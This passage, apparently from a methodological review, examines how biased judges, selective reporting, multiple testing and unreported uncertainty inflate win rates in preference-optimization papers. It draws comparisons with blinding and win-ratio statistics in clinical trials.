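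The leakage score can't show which judge is right, because it only measures disagreement between them. So Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on comparisons that people had already labelled, where one answer came from a model trained on GPT output, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 wrongly favoured that model more often than it wrongly favoured the other, by 17.8 percentage points. A gap that size would give two models that people liked equally win rates of 59% and 41%. The test had no unrelated judge for comparison, so part of this bias may reflect general tastes, such as a preference for long answers.

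Zhang and Ranganath want to check whether training achieved its objective, and a shared source of labels helps with that. But it can't show that people prefer the model's answers.

### When researchers can see who is winning

Researchers usually know which model is which, even when the judge can't tell. If they revise the judge's instructions while watching the new model's win rate, they can end up with a judge that favours that model.

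Drug trials have a similar problem when the analysts know which group received the drug. Page and colleagues found no estimate of how much this matters, because the only study that recorded whether analysts knew had too few suitable trials. No one has measured how much such knowledge distorts win rates either, though Thomas and colleagues' false findings show that changing a model's instructions can make an effect appear where none exists.

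The remedy is to tune the judge's instructions on a separate sample and then stop changing them. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which news summaries were better, and they adjusted its instructions on a small sample checked by people before applying them to a larger set. In an alignment paper, the tuning sample should contain answers from models outside the comparison, and the judge should be tuned to agree with people. A colleague could also replace the models' names with random codes until the instructions are final.

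### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence supports using a judge from another model family, since leakage fell as the judge became less closely related to the source of the training data. But judges from different companies may not be independent. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage relative to each other, with scores of −0.1% for the Mistral students and 1.7% for a second set based on Qwen. Perhaps neither favoured its own student, or perhaps they had similar preferences and favoured the same answers. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't tell how closely two models are related.

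A panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one member. Suppose people like two models equally, two judges unrelated to either model pick each one half the time, and a third judge, related to the new model, picks it 62% of the time. If the judges err independently, a majority vote picks the new model 56% of the time, which halves the bias. Roytburg and colleagues used a panel of this kind but warn that its labels may also be biased. A majority vote won't remove a bias that all three judges share, such as a preference for headings and bold text.

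The evidence on rewriting answers in a uniform style is mixed. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers while keeping their meaning. For GPT and Gemini judges, removing differences in style cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing differences in formatting cut it to 9.8%. For Llama and Gemini judges, either change cut the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. In the test with human labels, paraphrasing slightly increased GPT-4's lean towards related models, from 17.8 to 18.7 points. Rewriting can also make a good answer worse or a bad one better.

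Telling the judge to avoid bias didn't reduce the lean either (18.3 points), and asking it to reason step by step reduced the lean only to 15.6. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and made some Qwen judges favour their own answers more. Adjusting the judge's scores using a separate calibration sample worked best in Li and colleagues' test, reducing the lean to 7.3 points. The statistical controls for length and style are another option.

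Blinded human checks provide the best evidence about what people prefer. Human raters have biases too, but the judge didn't produce the training labels on their behalf, so agreement with the raters is a more independent test. In trials, independent assessors also make blinding easier. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials in which some of the people involved knew the treatments. Only 26% reported blinded assessment, but the figure rose to 71% when the assessors had no other role in the trial. Raters from outside the research team would be the equivalent in a win-rate study.

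Researchers can test blinding by asking assessors to guess which treatment each patient received. In simulations from *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, bias was usually close to zero when the guesses were random, but could grow when blinding failed. Kahan and colleagues note that trials rarely test for or report accidental unblinding.

The same test can mislead when the assessor is a language model. Li and colleagues asked judges to pick out their own students' answers from pairs. GPT-4o was right 52% of the time, Gemini 44% and Llama 30%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and Gemini showed some of the strongest leakage, even though their scores would suggest they were blinded. A judge can respond to familiar features without being able to identify their source. The test can also make a blinded judge look unblinded, because a judge that expects the new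 model to be better will often identify it correctly by picking the better answer.

A more informative test is to give the same pairs to a related judge, an unrelated judge and blinded human raters. If only the related judge rates the new model higher than people do, its connection to the model is a likely cause. Alignment researchers can run this test on saved answers even after a paper is published. Clinical trial researchers often can't reassess outcomes later, and *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no analysis can reliably correct the bias once it is in the data.

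## How much of a reported gain survives selection and repetition?

Even a blinded judge with no ties to either model will favour one of them by chance on some sets of prompts. If researchers run many comparisons and report the best one, chance variation looks like a gain. The gain may shrink or disappear when someone repeats the comparison with new prompts, a new training run or a new judge. How much of the gain survives depends on what the researchers selected and what the repetition changes.

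### Where selection enters

Selection starts during training, when a run produces several checkpoints and researchers can publish whichever scores best. They also choose the training settings, which can affect the score more than the method does. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with ordinary DPO at five values of the setting β. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 6.6% to 19.2%.

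Their own method adjusts β during training to keep β(d₊ − d₋) near a target. They used separate data to narrow the target to between 0.35 and 0.45 before the main evaluation, and report AlpacaEval 2 results for three targets in that range.

| Target | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.40 | 22.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.45 | 21.1% | 18.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 19.2% | 17.2% |

The headline results use the best target for each model, 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen, and give gains over DPO of 3.5 and 4.9 points. Averaged over the three targets, the gains are 2.4 and 2.7 points. The method beats DPO at every target on both models, so selection doesn't explain the whole gain. But with a target of 0.40 for both models, the rival method ε-DPO would have beaten it on Qwen, with 19.4%.

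Results also vary by chance with the random seed, which determines things such as the order of the training data. When Li trained the same model with ordinary DPO under five seeds, its accuracy on school mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A researcher who published only the best of five such runs would overstate the method's average accuracy by about 2.6 points.

Researchers also choose the judge and write its instructions. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score single answers from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.67 when the instructions included scoring criteria and a reference answer, 0.59 without the criteria, 0.64 without the reference answer and 0.49 without either. GPT-4o's repeated scores were almost equally consistent in all four cases, so rerunning the judge would not have revealed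 the weaker agreement with human scores. These figures don't carry over directly to win rates, but a paper could use any of the four versions without raising suspicion.

Finally, researchers choose which benchmark and which number to emphasize. In Qu and colleagues' results for Qwen, a method called CPO scores higher than DPO on the raw win rate (14.5% to 13.1%) but lower on the length-controlled win rate (16.5% to 17.2%), and the two tie on MT-Bench (7.6 each).

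### What the best of ten is worth

If a researcher runs m independent tests and each has a probability α of a false positive, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − α)^m.

If a new method and its baseline are equally good, twenty independent two-sided tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of showing at least one false difference in either direction. The chance that at least one test falsely favours the new method is 40%.

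Selection also exaggerates the size of a gain. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each is tested on its own 805 prompts. With no ties, chance gives each win rate a standard deviation of 1.76 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest win rate will average about 52.7% (50 + 1.54 × 1.76), even though every checkpoint's true win rate is 50%.

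| Equally good models tried | Average exaggeration, 805 prompts | Average exaggeration, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 3.3 points | 4.2 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 5.0 points |

These figures are too high for most real papers, because all the checkpoints usually answer the same prompts. If the set happens to contain many prompts that suit this kind of model, all ten scores rise together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that shared luck. Only the luck that differs between checkpoints matters. If ρ is the correlation between their chance errors, the exaggeration becomes

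1.54 × 1.76 × √(1 − ρ),

which is 1.9 points for ρ = 0.5 and 1.2 points for ρ = 0.8. Checkpoints from the same run write similar answers, so their ρ should be high. Models trained with very different settings will have a lower one.

Some of the winner's lead may also be real. If the ten checkpoints' true win rates vary as much as the noise does, the best-scoring one will lead the average by 3.8 points, and about half of that lead will be real. Picking the top scorer is therefore a sensible way to choose a model, but its measured win rate is too high.

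### Corrections and held-out prompts

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twenty tests, a result must reach p < 0.0025 instead of p < 0.05. Even when the tests share prompts, the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is 20 × 0.0025 = 5%.

Holm's version of the Bonferroni correction gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. For m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.300. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0125, so only the first passes. Holm's thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first three pass.

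Both corrections require counting every test, including those that researchers ran but left out of the paper. They don't reduce the estimated size of a gain, so a checkpoint that passes can still look better than it is.

Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing a model on one set of prompts and then scoring it once on held-out prompts that played no part in any choice. Luck on the held-out prompts can't have affected the choice, so the exaggeration disappears on average, and a single comparison needs no correction for multiple comparisons. This no longer holds if the researchers then change the model and test it on the same prompts again.

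Prompts collected in a later month can repeat earlier ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 7.3% of the prompts its authors received from Chatbot Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Researchers who collect held-out prompts from users should therefore remove any that match older ones.

Held-out prompts can't reveal every kind of selection. If researchers picked a judge because it favors their model's style, it will favor that style on new prompts too. If they published the luckiest of five training runs, that model is better than the other four, but the next run of the same method probably won't match it.

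| What the researchers selected | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint or setting that got lucky on the test prompts | New prompts |
| The best of several training runs | New runs with different seeds |
| A judge, or instructions for it, that favour the method | Another judge, or human raters |
| The most flattering benchmark or metric | Results on all the benchmarks and metrics that the researchers tried |

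A plan registered in advance would stop researchers from making these choices after seeing the results.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the best-known study of selection in AI rankings. Several of its authors work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was about to launch its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. These counts are estimates because models can give wrong answers about who trained them.

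A company could test many model variants in private and release only the one with the highest score. The paper estimates this advantage by simulating variants with an average rating of 1200 and recording the highest score among them. Its summary of findings says that testing ten variants adds about 100 points to the best score, but its fuller description of the simulation gives about 50 points for twenty variants. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of decided votes, and a 50-point lead to 57%.

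"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports two tests on the live site. In the first, two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, submitted under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. In the second, two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that is allowed to publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. With margins of error of about 20 points on each score, publishing the higher score of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average.

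Arena also objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread for the variants' scores, and that this spread determined the result. Arena estimated that a company running 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. The paper's appendix, which assumes 50 identical variants, gives about 18 points for the same case, but its approximation is too high for 50 draws, and the exact average is about 14. Any of these gains would raise an expected win rate from 50% to no more than 53%.

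The much larger gains in the simulation depend on real differences between variants. For the best of twenty variants to gain 50 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, but noise at 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of only about 6. Arena responds that such a gain reflects a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. This is a reasonable defence of the winner's score, but a weaker defence of the ranking if some companies test many more variants than others. Arena says any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* found no private tests by academic laboratories.

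A related problem emerged at the Llama 4 launch, when the model on the leaderboard differed from the one on general release. In a statement quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025), the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the listed model was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". They promised to add the downloadable version.

Companies can also use data from Chatbot Arena to train for this kind of test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports another experiment, which fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model with different shares of Arena data and compared each with Llama 3.1 8B on the Arena-Hard prompts. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

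Arena replied that the result doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena's human votes, because Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of prompts and a model judge. The result still matters for alignment papers that report Arena-Hard, since a new method can win only because its training data resembles the benchmark's prompts more closely than the baseline's data does. A multiple-choice test can't show whether the Arena data also made the answers more useful to people.

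Arena has since changed its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena's policy dated April 30, still lets companies test several variants and see the results privately, but the score of a variant they then release is preliminary until it has enough new votes. New votes work like held-out prompts, because the company didn't have them when it chose the variant. If Arena pools them with the old votes, they remove the exaggeration only gradually. If luck had added 14 points to a model's score after 3,000 votes, about 7 would remain after another 3,000.

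*The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing the scores of variants that a company withdraws, but the policy doesn't require this. Willison had criticized the operators' first response for omitting it. Without those scores, outsiders don't know how many attempts preceded a published result, so they can't correct for them.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Papers that introduce a new method usually compare it with a few others, each paper using its own models and data. Li instead compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, using the same data, software and starting model (Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters). Li trained each version five times and measured accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems, then tested the other 19 versions against the original with a Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of 0.0026.

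Here are the results for ordinary DPO, the four best versions and the two worst.

| Method | Average accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 points | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 points | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.6% | +2.8 points | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 points | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.8% | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 points | 0.020 |
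| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 points | below 0.0001 |

No version was significantly better than DPO after the correction, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Holm's method gives the same result, because ORPO's p-value is well above the method's second threshold of 0.0028. Without a correction, ORPO and DPOP would both have counted as improvements, and researchers who tested only one of them could have reported a significant gain from the same runs.

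This result doesn't show that the versions are equally good. Li states that five runs per method give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but at the corrected threshold the chance is actually about 2%. An 80% chance would require a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points if the runs vary as much as DPO's did. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points has an uncorrected 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 7 points, so ORPO may well be better than DPO on this task, but finding out would take more runs.

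Li also discovered that the software had ignored the seed when ordering the training data, so many training runs that should have differed were identical. For 12 of the 20 versions, the final training loss was the same under all five seeds. Their accuracies still varied, so it is unclear how independent the repetitions were. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods three times each, and their ranking did not change. Other teams that use the same software may be reporting identical runs as independent repetitions.

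The order of the methods changed with the size of the model, however.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% |

SimPO and SFT swapped places, with SimPO moving from last to first. Li trained the larger model with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. LoRA made little difference in a test at 3 billion parameters, so it probably doesn't explain the reversal.

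Much of the reversal at 7 billion parameters reflects the format of the answers. The accuracies in the table count a final answer as correct only if it is in a set format. Li also marked the answers with a more flexible rule, which lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points and raises SFT's by 3.9. Both then score about 80% to 81%, which nearly closes a gap of 9.4 points. On a harder mathematics test, five methods that had differed by 19.3 points at the smaller size were within 0.54 points of each other, too close to rank.

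Li's study measured correctness on mathematics problems, not how often a judge prefers an answer, so a method that failed here could still raise a win rate. Li also ran every version with its default settings, and better tuning might have helped some. The training pairs came from the model's own attempts at similar problems, not from human preferences. The study is still good evidence that a ranking from one small model and one scoring rule may not hold for another.

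### The same models with a new judge

Arena-Hard v0.1 originally used a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 as its judge. OpenAI has since retired that model, so nobody can rerun the older comparisons exactly. As the nearest available substitute, Qu and colleagues took the Llama 3 8B models that the researchers who introduced SimPO had released and tested them on both versions of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

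| Model | v0.1 | v2.0, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Every preference-optimized model scored below the SFT model on both versions of Arena-Hard. On v0.1, even the closest model, CPO, had a confidence interval that didn't overlap with SFT's, so chance in the selection of prompts probably doesn't explain the result. In earlier Arena-Hard results, such as those that Li, Xia and colleagues list, these methods had scored above SFT.

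The v0.1 column is better evidence about the effect of changing the judge, because the prompts and the baseline stayed the same. The v2.0 test also used new prompts and a much stronger baseline, o3-mini, so it can't isolate that effect. o3-mini beat most of these models almost every time, which makes them hard to tell apart. SimPO is ahead of DPO on v0.1 and slightly behind it on v2.0, but the v2.0 gap is within the margin of error.

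Even on v0.1, more than the judge may have changed. Retesting a released model normally means generating new answers, which software updates can affect. The scoring may also have differed, since the current version of Arena-Hard gives extra weight to strong preferences. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers would need the original answers and scoring rule.

Qu and colleagues note that the same models did better than SFT on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. In their own AlpacaEval 2 results for methods trained on Llama 3 8B, SimPO had a length-controlled win rate of 19.7%, DPO 19.2% and SFT 6.8%. Only ORPO, at 6.4%, was below SFT. A paper about SimPO could therefore report a large gain or a clear loss, depending on which benchmark and judge it used.

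It is not clear which result is closer to what people would say. Preference training may have damaged the models' technical ability, causing errors that GPT-4.1 detects and the older judge missed, but Qu and colleagues' other tests count against general damage. In their own training runs, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 49.2% for SFT to 55.0% with DPO and 52.5% with SimPO, and the released models gave very similar results. Alternatively, the older judge may have had the same preferences as the GPT-4 model that rated the training data, while GPT-4.1 has fewer of them. Human verdicts on the same pairs of answers would help distinguish these explanations.

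AlpacaEval 2 has the same problem because its standard judge is the same GPT-4 Turbo model. If researchers have published their models' answers, others can at least give those answers to a new judge. When a company announces that it will retire a judge, researchers can run the old and new judges on the same answers while both are available and measure how the results change. They can also use a second judge from the start whose weights are downloadable, since no company can withdraw saved copies.

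## How large is the gain, and how sure can one be?

A gain that holds up with new prompts and a new judge can still be too small to matter, or it can hide a more important loss. Some heart trials also count wins between pairs of patients, and cardiologists have argued at length about how to report the result.

### What a win rate leaves out

Suppose a new model gives slightly better answers than the baseline on 90% of prompts and dangerously wrong ones on the other 10%. It can have a 90% win rate. If each small improvement adds 1 point of value for the user and each dangerous answer subtracts 50, the new model is worse by an average of 4.1 points per prompt.

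Converting the win rate into other units doesn't reveal the problem, because those units are calculated from the win rate alone. For a win rate p, the odds are p/(1 − p), the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and the lead on the Elo rating scale from chess is 400 × log₁₀(odds) points.

| Win rate | Odds | Log-odds | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 | 0.08 | 14 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 | 35 |
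| 60% | 1.50 | 0.41 | 70 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 | 382 |

Each row expresses how often the new model wins in four ways. The Bradley–Terry model treats the log-odds as a difference in strength, but strength there means only how reliably one answer beats another, not how much better it is. If every judge prefers a new answer that merely corrects a spelling mistake, the difference in strength is enormous even though the improvement is small.

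A win rate also measures only what its prompts test. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, trained Llama 3 8B with several preference methods and tested the resulting models on school mathematics problems. R-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.0% to 40.3%, while accuracy in mathematics fell from 68.7% to 43.9%. SimPO raised the win rate to 43.8%, and accuracy fell to 50.7%. RePO, their simplified version of SimPO, reached a win rate of 46.7% and kept accuracy at 66.5%. When they ranked the training answers with a different reward model, all three methods raised accuracy above the starting model's, by 0.7 points for RePO, 2.7 for SimPO and 6.7 for R-DPO. Win rates rose with both reward models, so the increase did not show whether accuracy in mathematics had fallen.

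### The margin of error on one win rate

Treat the prompts as a random sample from all the prompts that matter, and leave out ties. Each prompt then has a value of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). Averaging N independent values divides the variance by N, so

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N).

For a win rate of 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, the standard error is √(0.25/805), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 3.5 points. With Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and the same win rate, it extends about 4.4 points each way.

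The formula overstates the standard error if some values are ties or probabilities. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the general version, which replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the values. If a fifth of the 805 prompts are ties and the rest split evenly between wins and losses, the standard error falls from 1.8 to 1.6 points.

Related prompts, by contrast, increase the standard error. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Arena-Hard has a milder version of this problem, since its designers drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. If the two verdicts within a topic always agreed, the 500 prompts would give only as much information as 250 unrelated ones, and the standard error would rise from 2.2 to 3.2 points. The real increase is probably much smaller, and researchers can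 calculate it from the verdicts.

AlpacaEval's prompts come from five older collections, and this grouping is harder to correct for. A researcher who wants to generalize to other collections has a sample of only five, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual correction understates the error with so few groups.

### Comparing two methods on the same prompts

Most papers compare two methods' win rates against the same baseline on the same prompts. The two methods usually win and lose on many of the same prompts, so the simplest estimate of the gap's standard error, the square root of the summed variances, is usually too large. That estimate assumes each method answered separate prompts, and it gives 2.5 points for two win rates near 50% on 805 prompts.

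A paired analysis uses this. For each prompt, subtract method B's value from method A's and call the result d. The average of d is the gap between the win rates, and

standard error of the gap = √(variance of d / N).

If there are no ties, d is 1 on prompts where only A beats the baseline, −1 where only B does, and 0 where A and B get the same verdict. If the verdicts differ on a share q of the prompts and the gap between the two win rates is g, the variance of d is q − g².

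Suppose only A wins on 14% of the 805 prompts and only B wins on 11%. The verdicts differ on a quarter of the prompts, and A leads by 3 points. The standard error is √(0.249/805), or about 1.8 points. The 95% interval is therefore 3 ± 3.5, or roughly −0.5 to +6.5, so A could be slightly worse than B or clearly better.

For two similar models, it is reasonable to guess that the verdicts differ on a quarter of the prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of the gap between two models' scores was usually close to that of a single model's score. At a win rate of 50%, the two standard errors are equal when the verdicts differ on a quarter of the prompts. However, Wang's data come from tests with right answers, so win rates may behave differently.

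Wu and colleagues report leads of about this size or smaller for RePO. The table shows RePO's lead, in percentage points, over the best of eight rival methods on each measure.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +2.9 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, different reward model | +2.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.2 | +1.5 | −3.5 |
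| Gemma 2 9B | +1.2 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

Wu and colleagues report length-controlled leads of 0.2 to 2.8 points and write that RePO "consistently and significantly outperforms" existing methods, but their results table has no confidence intervals. The largest raw lead on AlpacaEval 2 is 3.0 points, which would be statistically significant only if the judge's verdicts on the two models differed on fewer than about 19% of the prompts. That limit would be somewhat higher if many of the judge's probabilities were close to a half. The length-controlled win rate comes from a regression and needs its own interval, which researchers can estimate by recalculating the win rate on many random resamples of the prompts.

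RePO may still be better than SimPO. It leads in all four length-controlled comparisons, and the best of eight rivals has probably been a little lucky, which makes it harder to beat. But the four leads share the same prompts and judge, so they are not independent. Publishing the verdict for each prompt would let anyone run the paired analysis, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does the calculation.

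### Prompts, judges and training runs

A win rate can change on repetition for several reasons, and the usual interval covers only some of them.

| What changes | Does an interval calculated across prompts cover it? |
|---|---|
| The sample of prompts | Yes |
| Chance in one judge's verdicts or in a model's answers | Yes, because the recorded values already contain it |
| The choice of judge or its instructions | No |
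| The random seed used in training | No |

When papers report intervals, they usually account for the uncertainty from sampling prompts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, surveyed ten benchmarks and found this was true of AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Some other benchmarks rerun the same tasks and report only how much the score moves, which makes the interval too narrow. When Yorke reran the Arena-Hard judge, the overall score moved by about one point, much less than it could with a new set of 500 prompts.

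Researchers can reduce the chance variation in answers and verdicts by collecting several for each prompt and averaging them. Wang shows the benefit with two training runs tested on 500 software problems. An unpaired analysis found no clear difference between the runs. When the results were paired by problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors from zero, short of the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Averaging each problem's results over five successive checkpoints raised that figure to 3.5.

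Using more prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge. Messing had three judges rate the answers in 4,676 Chatbot Arena votes under five versions of the instructions, and took the average over all 15 combinations as the target. Intervals based on a single combination were reasonably reliable with 100 votes, but with 2,000 votes the 95% intervals contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra votes had narrowed the interval around one judge's opinion. Comparing two methods under the same judge removes the effect of any general leniency, but not the effect of a preference for one method's style.

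Training seeds can matter as much as prompts. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports raw AlpacaEval 2 win rates for a Mistral 7B model trained three times with each of two methods. SimPO averaged 33.8% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the new method, GAPO, averaged 38.2% with a standard deviation of 0.5. GAPO's lead of 4.4 points is too large to attribute to the seeds. RePO's raw lead over SimPO on Mistral was 1.5 points, slightly less than the 1.6 points by which two SimPO runs would differ on average if the standard deviation is 1.4. Adding a standard deviation of 1.4 points to both methods in the earlier example would widen the interval from ±3.5 points to about ±5. The wider interval is a rough upper figure, because differences between runs already include some of the random variation in the answers.

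The effect of the random seed varies greatly between tasks. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores varied between training runs by about twice the sampling error from a test of 1,000 items. In *CaveBench* (2026), two runs of KTO scored 47.8% and 50.3% on a reasoning test, while two runs of SimPO both scored 57.2%. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trained models to describe a language model's internal activity in words. DPO raised one score by 0.089, and the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.010 over five seeds.

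A significant result for one pair of models doesn't prove that one method is better than the other. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, the differences between these models were significant more often than random variation in the questions would explain.

### Win ratio, win odds and net benefit

In a heart trial, deaths matter more than hospital stays, but a standard analysis often counts whichever comes first. With the win ratio, which Pocock and colleagues introduced in 2012, researchers rank the outcomes by importance. They then compare every treated patient with every control patient, starting with the most important outcome, such as survival. If survival doesn't decide between the two patients, researchers compare hospital stays, then perhaps quality of life. If no outcome decides, the pair is a tie.

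If W, L and T are the shares of pairs that are wins, losses and ties for the treatment, Chiaruttini, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research*, define three measures:

win ratio = W / L

win odds = (W + T/2) / (L + T/2)

net benefit = W − L.

If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is p = W + T/2, where W and T are the shares of comparisons won and tied. The win odds are p/(1 − p) and the net benefit is 2p − 1, so both contain the same information as the win rate. For example, a win rate of 60% corresponds to win odds of 1.5 and a net benefit of 20 percentage points. The win ratio is different because it drops the ties.

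The TRILUMINATE trial, for example, compared valve repair through a catheter with medical therapy in 350 patients with a leaking heart valve. Among the 30,625 pairs of patients, there were 11,348 wins for the repair, 7,643 losses and 11,634 ties.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Win ratio | 11,348 / 7,643 | 1.48 |
| Win odds | 17,165 / 13,460 | 1.28 |
| Net benefit | 3,705 / 30,625 | 12.1 points |
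| Win rate, ties dropped | 11,348 / 18,991 | 59.8% |
| Win rate, ties as half | 17,165 / 30,625 | 56.0% |

In *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) argue that ignoring ties greatly exaggerates the effect, and they prefer the win odds in most cases. In *The win ratio in cardiology trials*, Pocock, Gregson and colleagues (2024) reply that the win ratio measures relative benefit and should be reported with a measure of absolute benefit. They recommend the net benefit, which they call the win difference, and advise against the win odds because they think it "lacks insight".

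Both sides reject a win ratio reported alone, and an extreme case shows why. *Win statistics applied to registry-based randomized clinical trials* (Rylance, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed five Swedish trials. In one, 89.7% of the pairs were ties after 30 days. The win ratio was 1.18, but the win odds were 1.02 and the net benefit works out at less than one percentage point. Neither ratio differed significantly from 1.

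For alignment papers, Pocock and colleagues' advice seems the better of the two, since readers can calculate the win odds from a win rate that counts each tie as half a win. The simplest policy is to publish the shares of wins, losses and ties, from which readers can calculate every measure. Papers also need to explain what they count as a tie. Under the rule that Zheng and colleagues used, a verdict that reverses when the answers swap places is a tie, so a judge with strong position bias will produce many ties between answers that people could easily tell apart.

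Ajufo and colleagues' other main objection is that a win on the least important outcome counts as much as a win on survival. In TRILUMINATE, the repair's net benefit was +0.8 points on death or valve surgery, −3.0 on hospital stays and +14.4 on a quality-of-life questionnaire. Patients knew whether they had received the repair, so some of the improvement they reported may have been a placebo effect. Pocock and colleagues share this concern and recommend showing the net benefit for each outcome.

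They also criticize DAPA-MI, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 heart attack patients. Its investigators had planned to count cardiovascular deaths and hospital stays for heart failure, but few occurred, so they switched to a ranked list of seven outcomes before seeing which group was doing better. The win ratio was a clearly significant 1.34, but weight loss, the last outcome on the list, contributed most of the net benefit, and the original outcome showed no effect.

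An alignment researcher could rank outcomes in the same way. A safe answer would beat a dangerous one, a correct answer would beat an incorrect one between equally safe answers, and the judge's preference would decide only the remaining pairs. A dangerous answer could then no longer beat a safe one because of its polished style. But the model that is slightly better on 90% of prompts and dangerous on 10% would still win 90% of the time, because each prompt counts once, so the researcher would need to report results for each level separately to show the danger.

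### Choosing the smallest difference that matters

With enough prompts, even a trivial gain becomes statistically significant. Trial designers therefore choose a target difference in advance. Cook, Hislop and colleagues (2015), in *Specifying the target difference in the primary outcome*, say that it should usually be large enough to matter to patients or doctors, and it should also be realistic. They describe seven ways to choose one, and at least three would work for win rates:

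- Researchers can anchor the win rate to something familiar. If users barely noticed the change between two earlier versions of a product, the win rate between those versions is a guide to what is too small to matter.
- They can ask users, or the people who would deploy the model, how often the new answers would have to be better to justify a change.
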